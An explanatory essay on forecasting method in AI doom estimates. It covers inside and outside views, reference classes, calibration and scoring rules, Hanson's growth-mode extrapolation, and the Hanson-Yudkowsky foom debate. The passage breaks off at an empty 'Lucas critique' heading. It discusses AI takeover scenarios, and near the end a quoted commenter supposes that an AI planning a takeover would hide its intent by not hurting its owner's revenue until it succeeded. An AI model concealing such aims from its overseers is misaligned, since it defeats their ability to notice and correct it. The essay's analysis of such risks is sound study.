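# Inside-view reasoning and reference classes in confident forecasts of AI doom

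## What are the inside view and the outside view?

A doom estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. People often write it as p(doom), and some who work on AI put it close to 100 per cent. AI has never caused such an outcome, so the estimate has to come from an argument, which usually takes one of two forms. The inside view is a forecast made by reasoning about the particular case and the causes at work in it. The outside view is a forecast made from the results of similar past cases. Forecasters call those cases the reference class, and the share of them in which the outcome occurred is the base rate.

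Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long argument about which of these methods to use for AI. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. In a mailing-list message titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the process behind an innovation instead of checking how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky (2005) replied in the same thread that no past situation resembled the arrival of AI closely enough to permit an outside view. Yudkowsky bases his own forecasts on causal arguments. His post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* quotes Hanson's forecast of machine intelligence, which is based on a short series of past jumps in growth, from animal brains to industry.

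Much of their early argument concerned foom, the nickname for a rise in one AI system's capability, within weeks or hours, that puts it far ahead of everything else. Either foom or doom, meaning AI killing everyone, could happen without the other, so a probability for one cannot be used as a probability for the other.

### Kahneman's curriculum project

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the terms "inside view" and "outside view" after one of Kahneman's projects went badly. In 1976 he was leading a team writing a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year of Friday meetings, the team had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and had taught a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down, without discussion, how long it would take to hand a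 finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

Kahneman then turned to Seymour Fox, the team's expert in curriculum development, whose own estimate was inside that range. He asked Fox to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and to think of them at the stage their own team had reached. Fox said about 40 per cent of those teams had never finished. All the ones he could recall finishing had needed another seven to ten years. Hoping for a reason to expect better, Kahneman asked how their own team compared, and Fox rated it slightly below average.

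The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on. It finished the book eight years later, and nobody used it.

The project took eight years, within Fox's range of seven to ten, but Kahneman calls the accuracy a fluke and warns against counting it as evidence for the method. Fox was relying on memory, with no records. In the earlier telling that Yudkowsky reprints in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, the 40 per cent failure rate becomes "an even chance of failure" a few lines later. The episode is better evidence of how the mistake came about. Fox already knew the facts that contradicted his estimate but had not connected them with the project until Kahneman asked. His answer also raised a possibility nobody on the team had considered, that they might never finish.

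Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew general definitions from the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and Hanson quoted them at length in *Beware the Inside View*, a July 2007 blog post. A forecaster who takes the inside view concentrates on the case at hand, considering the plan, the obstacles to completing it, scenarios of how the work will go, and the extension of current trends. A forecaster who takes the outside view chooses a class of cases similar in the relevant respects, finds out how they ended, and then judges where the present case falls among them. This forecaster ignores nearly all the details used in the inside view and does not try to predict how the project will unfold.

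The final judgment adjusts the figure for the class using some knowledge of the case. Kahneman calls that figure a baseline prediction, meaning the best guess of someone who knows only the category. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York City would start from the average for the city's women, then guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. Fox's remark about the curriculum team's ability was the same kind of adjustment, and it made a grim baseline slightly worse.

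Kahneman and Lovallo thought it obvious that the outside view would usually give the more realistic estimate when both views are applied with equal intelligence and skill. People who build scenarios tend to assume that the most likely one is probable, and that an outcome is impossible if they can't think of a scenario leading to it. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with officials delayed the textbook, and no sensible plan would have listed them. Small risks also add up, so a project that faces twenty independent risks of 5 per cent each has only about a 36 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

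In the same paper, the two psychologists concede that the outside view is conservative and "will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events", though it does well with common ones. Anyone who believes that advanced AI is an exceptional event can therefore accept the rest of the paper and still decline to apply the outside view to AI.

The terms have since picked up looser meanings. According to the entry *Inside vs. outside view* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, some people use "outside view" for a judgment that takes other people's disagreement into account, and some use it for a third-person perspective on a problem. A person who defers to experts takes an outside view in the looser sense without using any reference class. Hanson and Yudkowsky argue about the outside view in its original sense, in which the forecast has to come from past cases.

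### The planning fallacy

The curriculum team committed the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe confidently that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses to predict when they would submit. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days but took an average of 55.5, not counting four who had still not submitted two semesters later. Only 11 of the 37 finished by the date they had predicted. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had given when asked to assume that everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

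Students who expected to take longer generally did, however, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Their knowledge of their own work put their predictions in roughly the right order, but the predicted dates were about three weeks too early on average. Someone with last year's submission records could have combined the inside and outside views by keeping that order and making every date later.

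In a later experiment in the series, participants' optimism disappeared when Buehler and colleagues had them connect relevant past experiences with their predictions. Observers who forecast other people's completion times made more use of such experience, but they overestimated how long the work would take, so an outside view can also be wrong.

Yudkowsky accepts these findings for ordinary projects. His essay *Planning Fallacy* describes further studies by the same psychologists. In one, people who wrote out detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people without such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to complete their essays ten days ahead of the deadline but completed them one day ahead, exactly as they said they had with similar work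 in the past. Yudkowsky advises asking how long similar projects took and disregarding whatever seems special about one's own. He limits this advice to projects that are broadly similar to a class of earlier ones, and he denies that AI meets this condition.

It is less clear how much of this applies to doom estimates. The experiments concern people's hopes for their own tasks, and a catastrophe is not a task anyone hopes to complete, so the planning fallacy gives no reason to think forecasts of one are too high or too low. A more general warning does apply. In a review that Hanson copied into his 2005 message, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers warn that scenario thinking makes it easy to gather support for far-out predictions, and that the risk of overconfidence grows as people build up the case for outcomes with low base rates.

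Some bad forecasts are also dishonest. Flyvbjerg (2003), who studies large construction projects, objected that Lovallo and Kahneman had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. He also helped turn the outside view into a working procedure called reference class forecasting. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, and planners first used it on a tram line project in Edinburgh. They could draw on cost data from about 70 years of transport projects.

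### The reference class problem

An outside view places the present case in a class and assumes that its chance of some outcome equals the proportion of the class that had that outcome. But every case belongs to many classes, and the proportions differ, so forecasters must decide which cases to count. Few forecasters have 70 years of data on what they want to predict, and even those who do must make this choice.

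*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) includes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's example of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis. Someone estimating his probability of death could use the death rate among forty-year-old men or among people with tuberculosis. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 200 of the men and 1 in 5 of the patients die within a year. The second forecast would be forty times the first, though each would rest on a true statistic about a class he belongs to.

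Reichenbach's answer was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here that would be men of forty with tuberculosis, if there are reliable figures for them. The rule is sensible but limited, because each narrowing leaves fewer cases. If the forecaster adds the man's town, job and medical history, the man is soon the only member of the class, and there are no past cases to consult. The forecaster has to stop narrowing before then, and two reasonable people may stop at different points or narrow by different characteristics.

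Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that one can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. In *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023), he points out a circularity in choosing the right class. Intuitively, all the relevant evidence should determine the class, but it is unclear which evidence is relevant without an appeal to probabilities. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating a probability as only a personal degree of belief, as most people would treat a doom estimate, leaves open which objective considerations ought to constrain that belief.

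Fox's reference class was easy to agree on because the other teams were doing nearly the same job. In the 2005 emails, Yudkowsky and Hanson already disagreed about how similar past cases must be. Yudkowsky wanted data that came close to being independent and identically distributed, like repeated throws of one die. Hanson answered that many useful ways of comparing cases don't require this. Applied strictly, Yudkowsky's standard would have excluded even Fox's teams, which had different members and resources. But without any standard, a forecaster could present any loose analogy as a statistic.

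### Calibration and the price of extreme confidence

The most common way to check whether a forecaster deserves belief, whichever view they take, is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 90 per cent chance, about ninety of them will occur. Most people are overconfident when they are nearly certain. Kahneman and Lovallo report that respondents who say they are 99 per cent sure are typically right about 80 per cent of the time. The overconfidence does not show up when researchers ask respondents afterwards how many questions they got right. In judging their answers as a batch, respondents are in effect taking an outside view of themselves.

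Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. Suppose two people always say they are 99 per cent confident, but one is right 99 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. After one forecast, both will probably have been right, and nobody can tell which is better calibrated. Over twenty independent forecasts, the first has an 82 per cent chance of a perfect record and the second a 12 per cent chance, so a perfect record is some evidence of good calibration, though it still proves little. A doom estimate concerns a single event, and people disagree about whether anyone can judge the estimate in advance.

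Calibration also does not measure how well a forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. Where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Scoring rules correct for this by grading each forecast on the probability it gave to what happened. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of that probability, so a forecaster who gives an event probability *q* scores ln *q* if it happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. A perfect score is zero, and worse scores are further below zero.

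| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 99% | −0.010 | −4.605 |
| 99.9% | −0.001 | −6.908 |

If the event's real probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average score under the rule is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*. Forecasters who state a probability higher or lower than the one they believe should therefore expect a lower score.

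Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who moves from 90 to 99 per cent gains about 0.095 if the event happens and loses about 2.30 if it does not. The possible loss is about 24 times the possible gain, so the move raises the expected score only if the real probability is above about 96 per cent. Moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds only 0.009 if the event happens and again loses 2.30 if it does not, so the real probability has to exceed about 99.6 per cent. Likewise, an optimist who lowers a doom estimate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent gains 0.095 if doom never comes and loses 2.30 if it does.

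Kahneman and Lovallo's figure suggests that very confident people score poorly. On questions with two possible answers, people who say 99 per cent and are right 80 per cent of the time have an average log score of about −0.93. They would have done better, scoring −0.69, by saying 50 per cent to everything.

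## What did Hanson infer from the history of economic growth?

Hanson's reference class is the set of occasions on which growth suddenly became much faster and stayed that way. It contains only a handful of events spread over two million years, whereas transport planners who take the outside view can consult decades of past projects. He presented his forecast to general readers in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where "singularity" means an overwhelming departure from earlier trends. He divides the past into growth modes, eras in which the economy, or what preceded it, doubles at a roughly constant interval. Most inventions, even fire, writing and computers, barely changed the growth rate of the mode in which they arrived, but a very few started a new mode.

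### The eras and their doubling times

Hanson measures growth in the hunting era by population, which rose from about 10,000 of our ancestors two million years ago to about 4 million people when farming began. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, so each took roughly a quarter of a million years. The farming population then doubled about every 900 years. World output, the value of everything people produce, now doubles about every 15 years.

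| Era | Doubling time | Growth compared with the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times as fast | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times as fast | 10 by 2008 |

If the next jump resembles the last two, the economy will grow 60 to 250 times as fast. If eras last for a similar number of doublings, the jump is already overdue. Hanson also compares the present era with a much earlier one, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and so dates the jump to about 2075. The six doublings left to reach 16 would take until the late 2090s at 15 years each, so he seems to have assumed that growth would speed up in the meantime.

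These figures don't identify what would cause the next jump, so Hanson asked which innovation could affect enough of the economy, and settled on machine intelligence. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small share of output in rich countries. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which produced less than 10 per cent of US output. Wages, by contrast, make up about two thirds of all income in rich countries. Hanson expected machines to replace human workers through whole brain emulation, in which a particular brain is scanned in fine detail and a model of it is run on a computer. Manufacturers could then make workers as fast as the economy needed them, without waiting for children to grow up. His account of the cause is an inside view, and the outside view supplies only the size and timing of the jump.

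Kahneman and Lovallo had conceded that the outside view misses extreme events. Hanson's outside view predicts an extreme event, because every case in his reference class is one. Here the inside view gives the less extreme forecast. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes a reasonable inside view in which growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less this century. He tested this view by modelling world output since at least 10,000 BC.

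### From 15 years to a week

Dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months, but in his article Hanson gives the next doubling time as a week to a month. He doesn't explain the difference there, but the reason is probably in the technical paper behind the article, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In that paper, he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad DeLong had estimated it from population, assuming that people in poor societies lived close to subsistence.

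Hanson's preferred model combines the output of an old mode, *x*, with that of a new one, *y*, by the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A large *a* makes the economy switch abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and an *a* just above zero makes the change very gradual. The best-fitting value of *a* is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. In this model the industrial revolution is still under way, and the economy's doubling time is falling from today's 15 years toward industry's own 6.3 years.

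Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives 9 and 38 days, which is close to "a week to a month". But if Hanson calculated it this way, he mixed two sets of figures. The 60-fold jump is from 900 years to 15, while the fall from 909 years to 6.3 is a 144-fold jump. Using the fitted figures throughout gives the paper's answer of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

| Figures used | Doubling time of industry | Next doubling time |
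|---|---|---|
| Observed growth | 15 years | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Hanson's 2008 article | 15 years | a week to a month |
| Hanson's preferred model | 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Simple sum of four modes | 15 years | about 3 weeks to 4 years |

The last row comes from a rival model in the same paper, which adds the modes together. It fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. But it needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time to match the slow start of industry, and Hanson found that mode hard to interpret. The industrial revolution then becomes two smaller jumps, and a small jump next time would leave the economy doubling every one to four years. The two models describe the same history, but their estimates of the next doubling time range from nine days to four years, a 160-fold difference.

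His early forecasts also varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) expected a change within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. In an article from the same month, he argued from historical trends that fast growth might be about a century and a half away (abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*). By December 2000 he was writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

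Hanson tested the models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the next hundred years. World output grew 37-fold, while the simple sum predicted 35-fold and his preferred model only 22-fold, because it placed the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. His preferred model still gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, and he concluded that the models are better at predicting growth rates than dates. But world output has not approached that growth rate. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, it took from 2000 to 2019 to double.

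In a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson described how a new transition might feel if it were as gradual as the last. Growth would rise from 6 per cent in 2040 to 8 per cent in 2042, 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044 and 500 per cent in 2046. Finney (2004), who copied the essay to a mailing list, asked how this fitted with Hanson's earlier argument that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer.

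So Hanson was forecasting upheaval within a few years, on a scale most economists would find absurd. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether the growth would occur in one machine or across the whole economy.

### Why he expected no single winner

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) also inferred from the same history that pioneers gained less of an advantage with each successive transition (animal brains, humans, farming and industry). He offered three explanations for this decline.

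One possible explanation is that pioneers keep their lead for fewer generations, which gives inequality less time to build up. This would happen if rivals catch up after some fixed fraction of a doubling time and doubling times shrink faster than generations do. Another is that people have become better at sharing information. An animal with a better brain can pass it on only to its descendants, so the improvement spreads as they replace other animals, but a farmer can copy a neighbour's methods. A third is that economies have come to depend on one another. Britain began the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more on everyone else.

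Hanson admitted that the explanation from generations depends on how long a generation lasts, which matters for machines that could copy themselves quickly. He considered the trends towards sharing and interdependence fairly robust. He expected the next transition to bring moderate inequality and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

AI may not continue these trends. A commenter on the post noted that developers can keep an AI's code on their own server, while farms and factories are hard to hide and easy to imitate. Another reader of Hanson's blog agreed that no blacksmith had used industry to take over the world, but thought that the continent of Europe more or less had. If so, the forecast depends on whether an AI company is more like a blacksmith or a continent, which we can't tell from the growth data. Hanson himself expected winner-take-all effects among emulated minds,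 because investors would make vast numbers of copies of the few most productive people.

Hanson's inference also doesn't address what happens to those who take no part in the new mode. He wrote elsewhere that humans displaced chimps and farmers displaced hunters. A transition could spread its gains evenly among thousands of AI systems and still go badly for people. When a reader raised fears about AI, Hanson replied that, from the outside view, a small group taking over the world and the destruction of the human race are both unlikely. His evidence about pioneers supports the claim about a takeover much better than the claim about extinction.

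### UberTool and Engelbart

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing at length on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

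The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was by Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build tools for building better tools. His team made remarkable progress, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text later used on the web. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He knew of small teams that had suddenly become powerful, but he couldn't recall any that had done so by using tools to build better tools.

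Engelbart's story makes the UberTool plan look less plausible, but one failure cannot establish that the odds of success are below one in a hundred. Engelbart also wasn't trying to take over the world. Yudkowsky found the comparison with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought human brains had succeeded where Engelbart failed largely because what they produced improved their own abilities more quickly.

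Hanson defended such comparisons in a post called *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. He argued that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, and that which features matter depends on the purpose. Someone decorating a wall can treat a hammer and a mask as alike because they have similar colouring, but a carpenter calculating the force of a blow needs to know the hammer's length and the mass of its head. To reason about the arrival of machine minds, Hanson used concepts from research on innovation and economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested on other cases. Yudkowsky answered that putting brains, farming, industry and AI under the single word "singularity" nearly assumes Hanson's conclusion. His more basic objection was that statistics about past growth stop applying once the causes of growth change.

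### The odds he gave

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its risks already deserved attention. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In a post called *Setting the Stage*, Hanson put that chance below 1 per cent and said he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Both figures are for the chance of something close to foom, not the chance of doom.

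On the same day, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue. Hanson replied that he gave this a probability of between 1/4 and 1/2, so it would be only "one or two bits of surprise". Each halving of probability adds one bit, so a 1/2 chance corresponds to one bit of surprise and a 1/4 chance to two.

The two answers are compatible, but together they show how little of Hanson's confidence can come from the growth series. If the series has a 1/4 chance of breaking, the chance of a sudden jump by one AI after a break must be below 4 per cent to keep the overall chance below 1 per cent. If the chance of a break is 1/2, the limit is 2 per cent. Some breaks would make such a jump impossible, for instance if growth never sped up again. For the other breaks, the series can't justify a low probability because it no longer holds, so Hanson needs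 his other arguments, about small improvements and shared information.

### How much can so few cases support?

Hanson assumes that each jump in growth is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Even if that is true, two past jumps are weak evidence about the next one. Each of three draws is equally likely to be the middle one, so the third has only a one in three chance of landing between the first two. If the jump from animal brains to human hunters counts as well, the chance that the next jump falls within the past range rises to one in two. The trend in pioneers' advantages is no better supported, because Hanson didn't measure the advantages, and three of them in random order would run from largest to smallest one time in six.

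The early eras provide more cases, but their data are weaker. Hanson himself called the modes before hunting very speculative, and the size of the largest brain is not a measure of economic output. For the hunting era, he had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people at two million BC, and about half a million at some point between one million and 500,000 BC. He dated the second estimate to 750,000 BC, which makes growth look very steady, with the population doubling about every 220,000 years at first and every 250,000 later. If that estimate is dated to one million BC instead, the doubling time rises from about 180,000 years to 330,000. If it is dated to 500,000 BC, growth speeds up.

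Later figures are uncertain too. A reader of Hanson's blog noticed that the flattest stretch of DeLong's curve covers classical Greece and the Roman Empire, which historians usually regard as a time of great progress. Hanson replied that historians disagree about the size of the population then.

Growth may have accelerated continuously rather than in separate modes, as a larger population produced more ideas and those ideas supported a larger population. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a model of this kind, in which doubling the size of the world economy roughly triples the amount it adds each year, whereas steady exponential growth would only double it. If extrapolated, the model gives infinite output about 200 years after growth reaches 1 per cent a year. Hanson had tried a continuously accelerating curve, but it fitted much worse than his modes, with an average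 error of 10 per cent, and gave infinite output in 2004. A good fit is weak evidence here, though. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had built their own growth model warned that any curve will fit if the modeller can treat whatever it misses as error. They also thought the data were so bad that mathematics might add little to a verbal argument.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compares the two descriptions in *A note on historical economic growth*. He sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed, but he finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. He also notes that both descriptions imply a dramatic acceleration this century. The broad claim that growth could speed up enormously therefore has more support than Hanson's figure of a week to a month.

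Some readers accepted the outside view but rejected Hanson's reference class. Under *Outside View of Singularity*, a commenter named Tim proposed using genetic takeovers instead, a term from a 1982 book by the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith for the replacement of one carrier of hereditary information by another. Tim argued that farming and industry spread as ideas from person to person, while AI would replace brains and compete with the people who have them. He compared predicting AI from farming and industry to predicting the properties of neutron stars from gold and lead.

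Hanson answered that nearly every innovation is an idea, and that he couldn't apply a category in which "genetic" was a metaphor. He also objected to choosing the right data in advance. He thought an analyst should collect every relevant case and use statistics to find which ones make no difference, so a critic would do better to name a missing case than to exclude one. Tim replied that he had not asked Hanson to exclude any. Hanson's advice is good for an analyst with hundreds of cases, but with three or four, and no agreed measure of who gained what, the analyst has to judge which cases to ignore because statistics cannot identify them.

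### His later views on AI risk

Hanson restated his case in *Foom Debate, Again*, a post reprinted in the 2013 collection. He now described the transitions to humans, farming and industry as "useful if weak" evidence about what the next one would be like. He wrote that many dozens of new factors had influenced growth over the last few million years, but that growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. He counted an AI's ability to redesign its own mind as one more new factor, and thought it unlikely to produce foom unless research on economic growth gave a reason to single it out. If there were sixty such factors, three accelerations would give a base rate of 5 per cent, which isn't negligible, though this is the rate for a jump in the whole economy's growth and not for one machine's takeover.

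Hanson had different reasons for doubting that robots would exterminate people. In the 2008 article he accepted that intelligent machines could be selfish or even malevolent, and that wars between robots and humans were possible. But he argued that wars usually break out between largely separate nations and ethnic groups, and that nobody expects short people to murder tall people in their sleep. He thought robots that traded and worked alongside people would be unlikely to wipe them out. The comparison with short and tall people suits the emulated humans he had in mind better than it suits an AI that isn't copied from a human. He worried more about wages, which could fall too low for most people to live on, though anyone who owned even a small part of the new wealth could live comfortably.

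By 2019 he considered the danger remote. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and that it was too early for building a field of AI safety research to be useful. He also expected plenty of warning, because progress is rarely "lumpy": most innovation consists of many small improvements rather than a few large steps. Citation counts show no field of research in which a few papers account for most of the progress.

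Hanson was still sceptical in 2023, when he published an essay that Panickssery (2023) shared on the EA Forum as *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*. The essay predates the AI systems of the next three years, so it doesn't include his view of them. The replies were partly about whether companies would notice a dangerous AI in the ordinary course of business. Under *Contra Hanson on AI risk*, a commenter with long experience of writing software argued that companies fix the bugs whose cost they can measure and leave many others unfixed. The commenter added that an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to hurt its owner's revenue before the takeover succeeded.

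## Why did Yudkowsky reject the outside view for unprecedented events?

Yudkowsky's basic objection to Hanson's growth series was that its causes would change. He expected AI to replace human thought running at a fixed speed, which had been the main cause of economic growth in recent millennia. He first made this objection in *The Outside View’s Domain*, a dialogue published in June 2008, straight after Hanson's post on the outside view of the singularity. Hanson had ended that post by telling readers to expect excuses for treating the next singularity as an exception. Yudkowsky later told Hanson that this remark had annoyed him enough to write a parable.

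### Sleep, death and the candle

Yudkowsky's dialogue starts from an argument in Plato's *Phaedo*. According to the argument, sleeping and waking come from each other, and death comes from life, so life must likewise come from death, and the souls of the dead must exist in the underworld. Plato's listener agrees, but Yudkowsky replaces him with an invented sceptic, Phaecrinon, and makes both speakers familiar with Kahneman's research.

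In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Plato accuses Phaecrinon of taking the inside view when he says that death differs from sleep. Managers of late software projects also explain why their project is different, so Plato treats every difference Phaecrinon mentions as another excuse. Phaecrinon replies that Kahneman generalised across cases nearly as similar as tosses of the same coin, whereas Plato is generalising between processes with different internal workings. Someone who finishes their Christmas shopping a day early every year can't infer that they will also finish a textbook a day early.

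Phaecrinon's best example is engineering. Very few arrangements of metal, tubes and explosive fuel will land on the Moon, yet engineers found one before anybody had landed there. They used an inside view, modelling the parts in detail. Plato replies that people trust engineers because their calculations have worked many times before, so the outside view itself supports using the inside view here. Phaecrinon takes this as an admission that the outside view has a limited domain. But Plato's reply also implies a fair test for an inside view, which is whether the people using it have a record of successful calculation. In 2008, nobody reasoning about the inner workings of future AI had one.

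The two then disagree about what death resembles. A candle that has burned out does not light again the next day, so comparing death to a candle going out gives the opposite answer to comparing it to sleep. Phaecrinon thinks that people with different "self-evident" reference classes have no way to settle their dispute. If they argued about the internal process instead, they would at least be disagreeing about the same thing, and observation might eventually show who was right. Yudkowsky ends with a good reply from Plato, who says that two people who both take the inside view may only be "coming to agreement on folly", and that either of two conflicting outside views could still be more reliable.

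The dialogue is unfair as a parody of Hanson, because Plato has a single resemblance and no statistics, while Hanson had growth rates for several eras. It is more convincing as an argument against a rule of debate that always treats pointing out a difference as making an excuse, since nobody could criticise a bad analogy under that rule.

### Three kinds of problem

Yudkowsky turned the dialogue's distinctions into a scheme in *The Weak Inside View*, a November 2008 essay from the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

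| Kind of problem | Examples | Method | What the method can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts behave in precisely known ways | The first Moon rocket, a computer chip checked before manufacture | Strong inside view | An exact answer, even for something new |
| Many past cases had similar causes, and people tend to be optimistic | Textbooks, Christmas shopping | Outside view | A likely range, taken from past results |
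| The thing is new, and so are the causes at work | Self-improving AI | Weak inside view | Loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where support is lopsided |

Support is lopsided when nearly everything known about the causes supports the same prediction. Yudkowsky thought even this justified only limited predictions. He was willing to predict that "things should speed up here", but not that a doubling time would halve. He doubted that even a perfect reasoner could say in advance how long an AI would take to solve a given problem, since that may depend on features of the solutions that nobody has explored yet.

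In the dialogue, Phaecrinon says that such an inside view is much more uncertain than an outside view on Christmas shopping. He adds that even recognising which cases are truly lopsided is a strain, and that for some problems neither view may help. In a comment to Hanson, Yudkowsky again ranked the precise inside view as the most certain method, followed by the outside view and then the imprecise, or weak, inside view. He recommended the weak inside view for AI because he thought the two better methods were unavailable.

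Yudkowsky described his three-way scheme as "to some extent an argument produced after the conclusion". He had once used trends in computing to estimate when hardware would match the human brain, but stopped when he realised that the amount of hardware an AI needs depends on how well people design its software. When he and Hanson met in Oxford in 2008, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. It had never occurred to Yudkowsky that the theory ought to produce numbers.

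Nobody knows how often the weak inside view is right. Yudkowsky wondered how it had performed in past cases where it clashed with a simple extrapolation, but he couldn't think of any such cases. Without that record, the only check on the conclusion is the forecaster's own sense that the support is lopsided, which studies of calibration give little reason to trust.

### Moore's Law with faster engineers

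Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against anyone who extended the trend to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so the rate of improvement presumably depends on how quickly the engineers think. If much faster minds took over the work, the old doubling time would no longer apply.

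Five years later, in the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalled putting this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose graph continued smoothly to the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil immediately answered that superintelligent machines would keep Moore's Law going, and seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match.

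He then considered an extreme case. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that physics allows thought at least a million times faster than ours, though events in the outside world would not speed up. At that speed, a year of thinking takes 31 seconds, and the span from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing takes about 21 hours. If chips still took 18 months to double in speed, engineers thinking that fast would spend 1.5 million years of thought on each doubling.

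A simple calculation shows what happens if the engineers run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Computing speed would become infinite after three years. If the engineers moved to better chips continuously instead of once per doubling, their speed *s* would obey d*s*/d*t* = *ks*², where *k* is ln 2 divided by 18 months. The solution, *s* = 1/(1 − *kt*), becomes infinite after about 26 months.

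Yudkowsky did not believe these figures. He thought computing might rise rapidly to its physical limits and then stop. He kept only the qualitative conclusion that chips would improve much faster than before. This conclusion would be false only if chips became far harder to improve just as AI systems began doing the research, a coincidence he called a "specific unsupported miraculous irregularity".

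A reader of the 2008 essay pointed out that engineers already used computers to design chips, and that each generation of chips needed more help from machines just to keep the doubling time steady. Yudkowsky replied that he knew no systematic way to resolve their disagreement. The reader's point shows that faster machines don't automatically shorten the doubling time. But people were still doing much of the thinking, at the same speed as ever, so it doesn't show what would happen without them.

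### The Lucas critique

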